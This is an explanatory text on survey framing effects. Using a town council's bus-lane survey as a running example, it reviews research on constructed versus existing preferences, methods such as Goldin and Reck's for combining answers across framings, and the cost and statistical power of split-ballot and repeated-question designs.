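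These people probably had some preferences before the researchers asked. Presumably nearly all of them wanted a low rent and a short walk however the question was framed, but they seem to have had no fixed idea of how much extra rent a shorter walk was worth. This fits the views of Simonson and of Kivetz and colleagues better than the claim that people have no preferences at all. It also suggests that the council should expect trouble when it asks about trade-offs, because many residents may be sure that they want faster buses and plenty of parking without having decided how many spaces they would give up for a faster bus.

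### Show people their conflicting answers

Another test is to show people both of their answers and ask what they think of them. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon held half-hour discussions with business executives about principles of rational choice, then let them revise their choices. Most of the executives' choices fit the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally pressed the executives to follow the principles.

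Benjamin and colleagues designed a more neutral procedure and tried it with 596 Cornell students. The students chose between investment plans that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement, and saw the same plans in seven framings. For example, 25 percent chose a particular plan over another when a diagram showed two chance events in a row, compared with 43 percent when it showed the combined odds of each final result.

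Next, the researchers showed students pairs of their own conflicting answers and asked whether it made sense to answer the two questions differently. Students could change one answer, both or neither. As a placebo, they also saw pairs that already agreed. If students changed those too, it would show that merely offering a chance to revise prompts people to revise.

Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the results were clear:

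| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs that students made consistent | 46.0% |
| Placebo pairs that students changed | 1.9% |
| Possible inconsistencies present in the first answers | 22.4% |
| Possible inconsistencies left at the end of the second session | 8.4% |

Students sometimes made a different choice at age 50 depending on whether the question included an earlier decision to turn down a safe investment. Unlike other inconsistencies, this one did not decline, with a rate of 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Some students may really care about what they gave up to reach their current position. But about as many became more cautious as became bolder, so a simple theory of how past choices affect people's standards doesn't explain the inconsistency.

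Students may also have revised to please the researchers. Only 1 percent of those explaining a revision said they had answered as they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit this. Benjamin and colleagues identify two flaws that could have added to the pressure to revise. Students read that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" another in the other, which hints at an error. Matching plans also had the same letters across framings, so students could see which answers belonged together.

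Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by first letting people choose the rules they would be held to. They showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, rules such as transitivity. With real money at stake, participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. On average, about 85 percent accepted each rule, while about 10 percent accepted its reverse, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. The participants then chose between gambles, and the researchers pointed out any choice that broke a rule they had accepted.

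Wanting to follow a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who declined it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw a conflict between a rule and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. In 37 percent, they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they caution against generalizing too far.

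*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) supports that caution. It reanalyzed the data rule by rule to test whether people were more likely to fix a choice that broke a sensible rule than one that broke a reversed rule. It found robust evidence of this for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity. The other was that if you choose A from A, B and C, you should still choose A when C is no longer available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of more complicated rules even when a researcher points them out.

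How researchers offer the revision seems to matter a great deal. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the reversed rules because a sensible rule may look more attractive than it is next to an absurd one. They let people review all the choices related to a rule, including those that followed it, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break a rule. When they classified behavior rule by rule, about a quarter of it was a clear-cut violation. Nearly 70 percent of these violations were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ultimately declined to endorse it.

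One of their examples shows what such a reason might be. Two gambles both give a 20 percent chance of €30. The better one also gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and a 38 percent chance of nothing, while the worse one reverses those two chances. But 20 percent of the time, the draw that pays nothing on the better gamble would pay €30 on the worse one. A person who would hate to discover that could choose the worse gamble on purpose. Even so, Herweg and colleagues found significantly more intentional violations than mistakes for every kind of rule except the one broken here.

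Most of these rules relate different choices, so only some of the experiments are directly relevant to framing. Benjamin and colleagues' diagrams come closest to equivalent framings. People also aren't always so willing to revise their answers, as McKenzie and colleagues found with ground beef, where the wording may have carried information.

A resident's explanation may be more useful to the council than the revision itself. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, students who wanted to keep conflicting answers said 57 percent of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify them, and 25 percent of the time that some of the options were equally good. A resident who gives the first reason may see a difference that the council's staff missed. A resident who gives the second may have a settled view that the options are about equally good, with the wording only breaking the tie.

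### Ask again in a new framing

Someone who revises an answer may only be trying to look consistent. The council could therefore ask the question again a few weeks later, in a framing the resident hasn't seen. For example, a resident who decided to support the plan after seeing A and B could get C, where the first option is leaving the street as it is. If the resident still supports the plan, the revised answer probably wasn't just an attempt to look consistent.

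Benjamin and colleagues' second session was a partial version of this test. The students who came back weeks later answered the investment questions afresh, in a new random order, and then went through the revisions again. Their first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1 percent of the time, and their revised answers agreed 72.2 percent. If students had revised only to make their answers consistent with one another within a session, we would not expect revision to increase agreement between sessions. So they seem to have moved toward preferences that lasted.

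Over the study as a whole, inconsistencies between framings fell by almost two-thirds, but disagreements between sessions fell by only about an eighth. One reason is that about four-fifths of the students faced different sums of money in the second session, which could justify a different answer. Among students who faced the same sums, agreement between sessions rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent. Even they gave a different final answer more than a fifth of the time, so a consistent set of answers is only a moderately good guide to what the same person will say a month later.

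### Check experience, certainty and strength of attitude

People should be more likely to construct an answer when the subject is new to them. To study how preferences develop, Hoeffler and Ariely (*Constructing Stable Preferences*, 1999) needed something nobody had chosen before, so they used unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points a listener earned toward payment.

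Eighty-four students first practiced in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of the noises, and others also listened to them. A third group chose between two noises, one plainly better, and heard the one they chose. A fourth did the same with pairs that involved a real trade-off, such as a louder noise that earned more points. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences stabilized fastest in the group that had faced trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and making repeated choices both increased stability.

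Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that both sides of the debate are sometimes right, since people construct preferences in a new area and develop stable ones with experience. The council could ask whether residents take the bus or park downtown, and whether they had discussed the plan before the survey. If the framing effect occurs mainly among residents who had never thought about the plan, it becomes more likely that the question constructed their preferences. But the result would also fit Plott's view, because practice might reveal a preference that already existed.

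Certainty is a less reliable guide than it seems to whether a person held a preference before the question was asked. Krosnick and Schuman examined a large set of survey experiments in 1988 and found that, for most kinds of wording and order effects, people who called their attitudes intense, important or certain were about as susceptible as everyone else. A confident answer may reflect how easily the person came up with it. Hippler and Schwarz, however, attributed the gap between "forbid" and "allow" to weak opinions.

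People sometimes say they have no preference. Some of Benjamin and colleagues' students had chosen in a circle, for example preferring one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When the researchers invited them to rank the plans, they declined in 160 of 591 cases. The most common reason, given 46 percent of the time, was that they didn't know what they preferred. They said the plans were equally good only 15 percent of the time. A "don't know" option would let the council's residents say the same, although some may choose it to save effort.

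### Consistent answers can grow from an arbitrary start

People who give the same answer under every framing may have had a preference all along, but consistency doesn't prove it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec made this point in 2003 with experiments on what they called *coherent arbitrariness*.

In one experiment, business students at MIT looked at six products, including a computer keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, such as $23 for a number ending in 23. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The digits are effectively random, yet the fifth of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

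More than 95 percent of the same students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better-rated wine above the other. A researcher who looked only at how each person ranked the products would have seen sensible, consistent preferences.

In another of their experiments, participants heard a sample of an unpleasant sound. One group considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group considered 50 cents. Participants then named the payments they would need to hear sounds of various lengths. Both groups asked for more money to hear longer sounds, as anyone with settled preferences would, but the group that had first considered 50 cents asked for more throughout. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec concluded that people form their first answer partly from an arbitrary number and then keep later answers consistent with it.

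The size of the effect is in doubt. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on prices. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with sounds and found a much smaller effect than the original. But however common arbitrary starting points are, orderly answers don't rule one out. If everyone in the MIT study had considered $23, the answers would have been just as orderly, and the researchers couldn't have seen the effect of the number.

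The council's framings have this weakness because all four open with the same figure for parking spaces in use. Residents who form their view from that figure may answer every framing the same way, and the council could mistake their answer for an opinion they held before the survey. To check, the council would have to give some residents a different but equally accurate starting point, such as the number of bus passengers, and see whether their answers still agree across framings but have a different average. However, a different average could also mean that residents learned something relevant from the new fact.

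### Uncovered or newly made?

When people see that their answers conflict and settle on one, they may have held that preference all along or may have just formed it. Students in Benjamin and colleagues' study gave two main reasons for revising. In 46 percent of cases they said their first choice had been a mistake, which suggests that they already had a preference and had failed to act on it. In 38 percent they said that answering all the questions "made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that thinking had helped students understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that the students had formed new ones.

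The study's other results are mixed. In a model that treats departures from expected utility theory as errors, the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent from the first answers to the last, while the estimated average attitude to risk showed no clear change. This pattern would be expected if students were removing noise from preferences they already had. But first answers were not a good guide to revised ones in any of the seven framings, and students didn't tend to move toward the answers they had given in the simpler framings. If they had already had preferences, the simpler framings might have been expected to reveal them more clearly.

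A more direct test is to randomize which framing each person sees first. If reconciliation uncovers an existing preference, the order shouldn't affect the final answer. Suppose that, among residents with conflicting answers, 60 percent settle on supporting the plan after starting with B and 40 percent after starting with A. Then the order determined the final answer of at least 20 percent of them. Lawson and colleagues found an order effect of this kind in their side-by-side comparisons.

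Equal percentages would be encouraging but not conclusive. Residents who had never thought about the bus lane could form a view from the same facts and reach the same conclusions in either order. Kivetz and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in the whole debate, that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference because both the person and the situation have unmeasured features.

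Some researchers therefore care less about whether a preference existed beforehand. Benjamin and colleagues want to know what people would choose after full deliberation and without errors, and treat the revised answers as a step in that direction. Slovic quotes an article in which he, Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein argued that people who design surveys about the environment should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects," helping respondents build a view they can defend. This is reasonable advice for a citizens' panel that meets for a weekend, but not for a council that wants to know what residents thought before anyone asked them, since hardly anyone in town may have held the resulting view beforehand.

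### Matching the evidence to an explanation

The table applies when the council has repeated some questions in the same framing and randomized the order of framings. Most patterns favor one explanation without ruling out the others.

| Pattern of evidence | Best explanation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change about as often when the framing stays the same as when it changes | Noise | A small framing effect may be hidden, and evenly mixed considerations can also produce frequent changes |
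| The gap disappears among people who pass a comprehension check, or after clearer instructions | Misunderstanding | People who pass the check may also know more about the subject |
| The gap shrinks when everyone learns the fact that the wording hinted at | Information leakage | The added fact may have given people a view they didn't have before |
| A gap in a predicted direction survives those checks, and the framing seen first affects the reconciled answer | Construction | A weak existing preference may have played some part |
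| Answers vary within each framing and also shift between framings, mostly among people new to the subject | **Undecided** between construction and noise around a weak preference | On Zaller and Feldman's account, these may be the same thing |
| People understand both framings, keep their conflicting answers and say that the situations differ | **Undecided** between information leakage and a real difference in meaning | The reason may also be an excuse made up afterward |
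| People reconcile their answers, the order makes no difference, and the answer holds weeks later in a new framing | **Undecided** between an existing preference and a new one | People can form the same lasting view from the same facts |
| People give the same answer under every framing from the start | **Undecided** between an existing preference and construction from something all the framings share | Only a different starting point could reveal the shared influence |

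## Combining answers that differ across framings

Suppose again that 35 percent of residents support the bus lane under framing A, which puts the lost parking spaces first, and 60 percent support it under framing B. The local newspaper wants one number. The council could average the two and announce 47.5 percent, or it could publish the range. It could also estimate the views of residents whose answers don't depend on the framing, and report only those. Or it could say that the town has no settled answer.

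These choices differ in how they treat the people whose answers changed. Averaging amounts to a specific guess about what those people want, so it isn't neutral, and the guess is often wrong.

### Working back from two totals

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a way to estimate how many people's answers don't depend on the framing, even when each person answers only once. Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for targeted advertising. In their invented figures, 40 percent of customers agree under an *opt-in* policy, where the company needs permission first, and 65 percent allow it under an *opt-out* policy, where the company may use the data unless the customer objects.

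A customer who agrees under opt-in or refuses under opt-out has gone against the default. If a default never pushes anyone toward the opposite choice, that customer would have chosen the same way under the other policy, where that choice was the default. So 40 percent of customers would share their data under either policy, 35 percent would refuse under either, and the other 25 percent would go along with whichever default they got.

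| | Refuses under opt-in | Shares under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses under opt-out | 35% | 0% |
| Shares under opt-out | 25% | 40% |

Consistent respondents therefore make up 75 percent of customers, and 0.40/0.75, or about 53 percent, of them prefer to share. In general, if y₀ is the support under the less favorable framing and y₁ the support under the more favorable one,

share who are consistent = y₀ + 1 − y₁

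support among consistent people = y₀ / (y₀ + 1 − y₁)

The totals don't show what the other 25 percent want. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share their data could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of that group do, to 65 percent, if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to get this far:

- The framing has no bearing on what people prefer. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes which one is nicer to have.
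- Chance decides who gets which framing.
- People who would choose the same option under both framings really do prefer it.
- The framing pushes everyone it moves in the same direction.

The first assumption is a version of the equivalence check, and no formula can correct for its failure. Averaging Morris's figures for "amnesty" and a conditional "path to citizenship" would give 60.5 percent support for a policy that nobody was asked about. A researcher can satisfy the second by randomizing, but the other two depend on the respondents.

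### If the framing pushes people both ways

Some customers might resent a company that takes their data without asking, and refuse under opt-out although they would have agreed under opt-in. Let d be the fraction of customers who would go against both defaults. Then 0.40 − d would agree under either default, 0.35 − d would refuse under either, and the fraction who switch is the gap plus 2d, as with the bus lane.

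Since no group can be smaller than zero, d can be at most 0.35. At that value, 5 percent of customers would share either way and the other 95 percent would switch. Depending on what those 95 percent want, anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of customers prefer sharing, so dropping one assumption widens the range from 25 points to 95.

Most people may even choose one option under every framing while most people prefer the other. Suppose 55 percent of customers share their data under opt-in and 60 percent under opt-out. These totals could come from 15 percent who share either way, 45 percent who follow the default and 40 percent who choose against it. If everyone in the last two groups would rather have privacy, 85 percent of customers prefer it. This case is extreme and unlikely, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

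The estimate for consistent customers is more robust. When d is zero, 53 percent of them prefer sharing, and the percentage rises with d. So if the first three assumptions hold, a majority of consistent customers prefers sharing whatever the value of d.

The assumption that a framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction is fairly believable for defaults. A person who never gets around to filling in the form ends up with the default, and few people would reject an option just because it is the default. The assumption is less certain for wordings, since "keep exactly 800" may win over some residents and put off others. A researcher can look for subgroups that move the other way, which would disprove the assumption. But finding none doesn't prove it, because a subgroup's total can rise while some of its members go down.

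Response noise causes trouble here too. Imagine that 80 percent of residents support a plan whatever the framing, and that everyone gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time. Both framings will show 71 percent support. The formula will then classify every resident as consistent and put their support at 71 percent. If the council has measured its same-framing baseline and everyone has the same error rate e, it can correct each total before using the formula:

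true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here that gives (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70, or 80 percent.

### What an average assumes

Let c be the share of people who are consistent and p the share of those who favor the option. If half of the sample gets each framing, every person whose answer depends on the framing has an even chance of landing on either side. So

average = cp + (1 − c)/2

The average counts inconsistent people as if exactly half of them favored the option, whichever way the framing shifts their answers. Nothing in the data supports this assumption.

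Suppose 70 percent of respondents favor a proposal under one wording and 90 percent favor it under another. The average is 80 percent. If the second wording moves people only toward favoring the proposal, then 70 percent favor it under both wordings, 10 percent oppose it under both, and 20 percent switch. Among those who answer consistently, 70/80, or 87.5 percent, favor it. The average is lower because it counts the 20 percent who switch as half in favor and half opposed.

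Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows when this matters:

average − ½ = c(p − ½)

The average always falls on the same side of 50 percent as the view of consistent people, but closer to the middle. If the consistent people's view is the one that should count, the distortion therefore can't reverse the result of a simple majority vote, but it can reverse the result when a supermajority is required. Suppose a referendum needs two-thirds, and support is 60 percent under one wording and 72 percent under the other. If officials print each wording on half of the ballots, the measure gets 66 percent and fails. Among voters whom the wording doesn't sway, support is 60/88, or 68 percent, so the measure would have passed on their votes alone. Goldin and Reck suggest that in cases like this the choices of consistent voters may be the best guide.

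The average also depends on how many people see each framing. If the internet company shows three-quarters of its customers the opt-out version, the pooled figure is about 59 percent instead of 52.5, even though the customers are the same. Adding a third framing would change it again. Randomizing people across framings and pooling the answers is routine, but Goldin and Reck (2018), in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects*, conclude that it "generally does not identify a useful parameter," and the algebra supports them. Researchers still need to randomize, because the problem comes from the pooling.

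The formula for consistent people is biased when some people defy the framing, because it counts them equally as firm supporters and firm opponents. An earlier version of the same work, *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), notes that the result is still less biased than the pooled average. Suppose 5 percent of people defy the framing in the example with 70 and 90 percent. Then 65 percent favor the proposal regardless of framing and 5 percent oppose it regardless, so the true figure among consistent people is 93 percent. The formula gives 87.5 percent and the average gives 80.

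The formula's estimate is less reliable when framing has a strong effect on answers. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives the estimate's standard error, which grows as the consistent group shrinks. With 500 people per framing, the standard error is about 2 points in the privacy example. If the totals were 10 and 90 percent, only a fifth of people would be consistent, and the standard error would be nearly 5 points.

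An average is the right number in some situations. If voters will hear both wordings equally often during a campaign, and each votes according to the wording they heard last, the average predicts the result. Averaging ratings also works if one framing raises scores by as much as the other lowers them. But a researcher would need some reason to believe that the two effects are equal in size, and framings that sound like opposites are only weak evidence of that.

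### What do the inconsistent people want?

Reporting only consistent respondents removes the arbitrary half-and-half guess, but the council wanted to know what the whole town thinks, and this result covers only the people whose answers don't change with the wording. That is enough for anyone who holds that inconsistent people have no preference to discover. Otherwise, the consistent respondents represent the town only if being swayed by a framing is unrelated to what a person wants.

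People who answer consistently across framings often have different preferences from those who don't. Suppose customers who dislike sharing their data feel strongly about it, while those who would share don't much care. The first group will opt out when sharing is the default, but the second won't bother to opt in when it isn't. Privacy will then look more popular among consistent customers than it is among customers in general.

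Goldin and Reck examined this with records from a large American health care and insurance firm, first studied by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. Until April 1998, new employees joined the pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them at 3 percent of their pay unless they declined. Under both policies, the firm added 50 cents for each dollar an employee saved, up to 6 percent of pay. Enrollment was 49.1 percent under the old policy and 85.9 percent under the new one.

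Nobody randomized these employees, but those hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Enrollment was also higher under the new policy in every group that Goldin and Reck examined by pay, age, sex and race, so there was no sign of a push in the other direction. By the formula, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. What this implies for the whole workforce depends on what one is willing to assume about the rest:

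| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| Defaults may push people in either direction | 35.0% to 100% |
| Defaults push in one direction only | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, inconsistent employees are no keener to enroll than consistent ones | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Also, the two groups are equally keen | 77.7% |
| Or they are equally keen within each combination of pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
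| Or employees follow the default when too little is at stake to make choosing worthwhile | 69.2% |

A plain average of the two enrollment rates would be 67.5 percent, lower than any of the single estimates.

The evidence counts against the assumption that consistent and inconsistent employees are equally likely to prefer to enroll. Groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to enroll. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer to enroll. For the fifth row, Goldin and Reck therefore estimate what consistent employees of a given pay, age, sex and race prefer, and assume that inconsistent employees of the same description prefer the same. On that assumption, about 71 percent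 of inconsistent employees preferred to enroll.

The estimate in the last row does not rely on that assumption. Its model assumes that choosing takes effort, and that people make the effort only if they care enough about the outcome. Those who follow the default are then mostly people who see the options as nearly equal, so their preferences should be more evenly divided than everyone else's. In this model, only 56 percent of them preferred to enroll. The estimate is less precise than the one from matching, and it assumes that preferences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. Still, all three single estimates are well above half, so it is reasonable to conclude that most of these employees wanted the pension, but not to put much weight on the difference between 69 and 75 percent.

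The answer also depends on when it is measured. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a British panel survey. Automatic enrollment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but the gains were smaller after 36 months. Some people who looked inconsistent in their first year were apparently just slow to act. If the gap in enrollment narrows over time, so does the range of possible preferences.

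### Making people harder to sway

Matching fails if consistent and inconsistent people differ in some way the researcher hasn't recorded. Goldin and Reck instead suggest varying how easily the framing sways people without changing what they want. An experimenter could have some participants memorize a ten-digit number before they choose, or a company could shorten its opt-out form for some customers.

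They extend the privacy example by supposing that distracted customers give the original totals of 40 and 65 percent, while customers who can concentrate give 45 and 50 percent.

| | Share under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Consistent | Would share either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 40% | 65% | 75% | 40% |
| Able to concentrate | 45% | 50% | 95% | 45% |

Concentration makes another 20 percent of customers consistent and adds 5 points to the share who would agree under both policies. So only a quarter (5/20) of these newly consistent customers prefer sharing. This is direct evidence about some of the people who had been following the default, and they are much less willing to share than the others.

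It also changes the overall estimate. With 95 percent of customers now consistent, between 45 and 50 percent of all customers prefer sharing. The 53 percent found among consistent customers in the distracted condition is above that range, so a company that applied it to all its customers would have wrongly reported that most of them prefer sharing.

The method requires that distraction change only how susceptible people are to the framing. That seems safe when the distraction is memorizing a number and the question is a simple choice about data. It would be less safe for the bus lane question, where a rushed resident might miss a fact and form a different view of the plan. If the distraction barely changes how many people answer consistently, the estimate can also be very imprecise and possibly far off.

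### Different framings move different people

A person can be consistent across one pair of framings and not across another, but the discussion so far treats "inconsistent people" as one group. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (De Bresser and Knoef, 2025) reports a randomized survey experiment on Dutch pensions. Respondents could leave their contributions unchanged, or suspend or double them for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default raised the share choosing that option by the same amount.

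Even when two framings have equal and opposite effects overall, averaging their answers can leave a bias within subgroups. The suspension default had its strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, whereas the doubling default affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate, and above all impulsive people. An average over the two defaults could therefore be balanced for the whole sample but tilted toward suspension among people on low incomes. The effect on total savings also depended on what each person would have chosen without a default.

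Which people respond to each default is less certain. A version of the study from six years earlier, *Heterogeneous Default Effects on Retirement Saving* (2019), reported that the suspension default had a larger effect on women and a smaller one on university graduates. In both versions, the two defaults affected different people, which is what matters for averaging.

With several options and several framings, a researcher can also test whether any mixture of people who each pick the best option by their own standard could have produced the totals. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) derives the conditions that the totals must satisfy, even when each person's standard shifts with the framing. Some totals that look innocuous fail these conditions, in which case dividing the sample into people who follow the framing and people who ignore it would not accurately describe anyone in it.

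### Using only the choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel's main rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) is that one option is better for a person than another only if that person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the framing. A customer who shares under opt-out and refuses under opt-in has chosen each option once, so neither is better for that customer. When choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel recommend that economists "live with whatever ambiguity remains" rather than guess what the person wants.

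In the privacy example, the rule implies that sharing is better for 40 percent of customers and privacy is better for 35 percent, with no verdict for the remaining 25 percent. Only the first two groups have an answer that an economist could use to judge a policy.

The rule has some attractive properties. It never implies that people would be better off with something they have consistently turned down. It can't rank options in a circle, even for someone whose choices are very inconsistent. And when framing effects are small, it gives nearly the same results as ordinary economic analysis, so an economist can adopt it without first settling how common such effects are.

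Goldin and Reck also point out two drawbacks of this rule. Data usually show each person under only one framing, so researchers can't see which choices conflict. The rule also gives no guidance about the people whom the framing affects. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that the criterion can be incomplete, and proposes to fill the gap with an explicit model of what people pay attention to. This gives more definite answers, but they depend on the model being accurate.

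Adding framings makes the incompleteness worse, because a new framing can turn a clear case into a conflict but can never resolve an existing one. A researcher who tests 20 wordings may end up with hardly any verdicts, even if the respondents are no more confused than usual.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow a researcher to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these visitors want to be run over. Similarly, the council could set aside answers to framing D from residents who took "disagree" to mean a smaller bus lane. If the grounds for excluding an answer are debatable, the council can show the result with and without it.

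Bernheim and Rangel reject letting people choose which of their answers should count, because that decision is itself a choice made in a particular setting. If it conflicts with the earlier choices, a further choice would have to settle the matter, and so on without end. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't make a respondent's own view worthless. The reason a person gives for preferring one answer may expose a misunderstanding, which is a kind of evidence they accept.

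### A bias that every framing shares

None of these methods can remove an influence that all the framings share. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with people choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later, where either payment may be the default. Some people take the small payment under both defaults because they find it hard to wait, even though the larger one would serve them better in the long run. The formula classifies them as consistent, which leads to the conclusion that they prefer less money. Only a different comparison, such as one between two future payments, would reveal the impatience.

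The same worry applies to the pension figures. Goldin and Reck estimate that most employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enroll. Impatience could explain that, but so could a plan to leave soon, since employees had to stay for two years to keep the firm's contributions. The second explanation has some support, because groups in which more people wanted to enroll also had more people still at the firm two years later, and the relationship was very close.

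In the council's survey, the figure for parking spaces in use could have such an influence. If it raised support by 10 points in every framing, the totals without it would have been 25 and 50 percent instead of 35 and 60. The average would have been 37.5 percent instead of 47.5, and support among consistent residents would have been 33 percent instead of 47. Both results shift by at least as much as the raw totals, but the 25-point gap between framings, the only visible warning sign, stays the same.

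### Choosing what to report

The council should publish the total for each framing next to its exact wording, whatever else it reports, because readers can't recover the separate totals from an average.

The next step is to compare the range with the threshold that matters for the decision. If support is 70 percent under one framing and 90 percent under the other, a proposal that needs two-thirds passes either way, so the answers don't need combining. The bus lane is harder because 35 and 60 percent fall on opposite sides of a majority. If the framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, 35 percent of residents support the plan regardless, 40 percent oppose it regardless, and 25 percent give an answer that depends on which number comes first. Those three figures are more useful than any single figure because they show that neither side has a majority without the undecided 25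 percent, who could give one to either side.

Support among consistent residents, 35/75 or 47 percent, is worth adding, with a note that it leaves out a quarter of the town. The council should apply this figure to the whole town only if it has some evidence about the inconsistent residents, such as a comparison with consistent residents of the same age and bus use. If the council doubts that the framing pushes answers in only one direction, the totals are compatible with anything from 0 to 95 percent support. Asking some residents under both framings would then be more informative than further arithmetic.

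With four framings, the council can use the lowest and highest totals in the same way if it assumes that every resident would rank the framings in the same order from least to most favorable. It should choose the method before it sees the answers, because a council that wants the bus lane could otherwise find a reason to prefer framing B.

A public statement could read: "Support for the bus lane was 35 percent when the question began with the parking spaces lost and 60 percent when it began with the spaces kept. We estimate that about a quarter of residents would answer differently depending on the order. The survey does not show a majority for or against the plan."

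## What repeated asking costs and how to spend a fixed budget

If the council wants to publish a separate total for each framing, it needs enough answers to make each total reliable. It can recruit more residents, which costs money, or ask each resident more questions, which takes more of their time and may change their answers. How much it has to spend depends on whether it wants to average over a framing effect or detect one.

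### Averaging is cheap and detection is expensive

Suppose the council surveys 1,000 residents and about half support the bus lane. The standard error of that percentage, a measure of how far it is likely to differ from the true figure by chance, is √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. If a random half of the residents get framing A and the rest get framing B, the average of the two percentages has the same standard error, because it still uses all 1,000 answers.

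The gap between the two totals is less certain. Each total comes from only 500 people, and the errors in both affect the gap:

standard error of the gap = √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent *power*. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points here. If the wording moved support from 47 to 53 percent, about half of such surveys would miss the change.

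With two equal groups and answers near 50 percent, the number of people needed for 80 percent power is

people = (2.8 / gap)²

A 10-point gap takes about 780 people, a 5-point gap 3,100 and a 2-point gap 19,600.

With four framings, each goes to only 250 residents. The standard error of the average is still 1.6 points, but the standard error of the gap between any two framings is 4.5, so the council can reliably detect only gaps of about 12.5 points or more. Four framings also make six pairs to compare, and if the wording had no effect, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about a fifth of the time. Dividing the 5 percent by six corrects for this, but raises the smallest detectable gap to nearly 16 points.

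Using more framings does reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose support varies across all the reasonable wordings the council could have used, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of two randomly chosen wordings then has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of wording alone, and the average of four has a standard error of 5 points. Recruiting more residents doesn't reduce this error. So a council that wants to estimate average support across wordings should use many framings, while one that wants to know whether a particular change of wording matters should use few.

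### Asking the same person twice

If all 1,000 residents answer both A and B, the council can compare each person's two answers. At the switching rates in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, 21 percent in one direction and 7 percent in the other,

standard error of the gap = √((0.21 + 0.07 − 0.14²) / 1000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

That is half the standard error of the split ballot, which would need about 3,800 people to match it. If recruiting a resident costs $4 and each question costs 20 cents, asking 1,000 people twice costs $4,400 and asking 3,800 people once costs about $16,000.

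But carry-over can shrink the effect, as it did in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, from 32 points among first answers to 14 overall. For that problem, asking each person twice would have made the effect harder to detect. In a sample of 1,000, a 14-point gap measured within persons would be about 9 standard errors, while a 32-point gap in a split ballot would be about 11.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested whether such large losses are typical. They compared designs across six studies and found that measuring the outcome twice tended to give the same results as measuring it once, with much more precision. They estimate that a study needing about 1,000 respondents when it asks once needs only 200 to 600 when it asks twice, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

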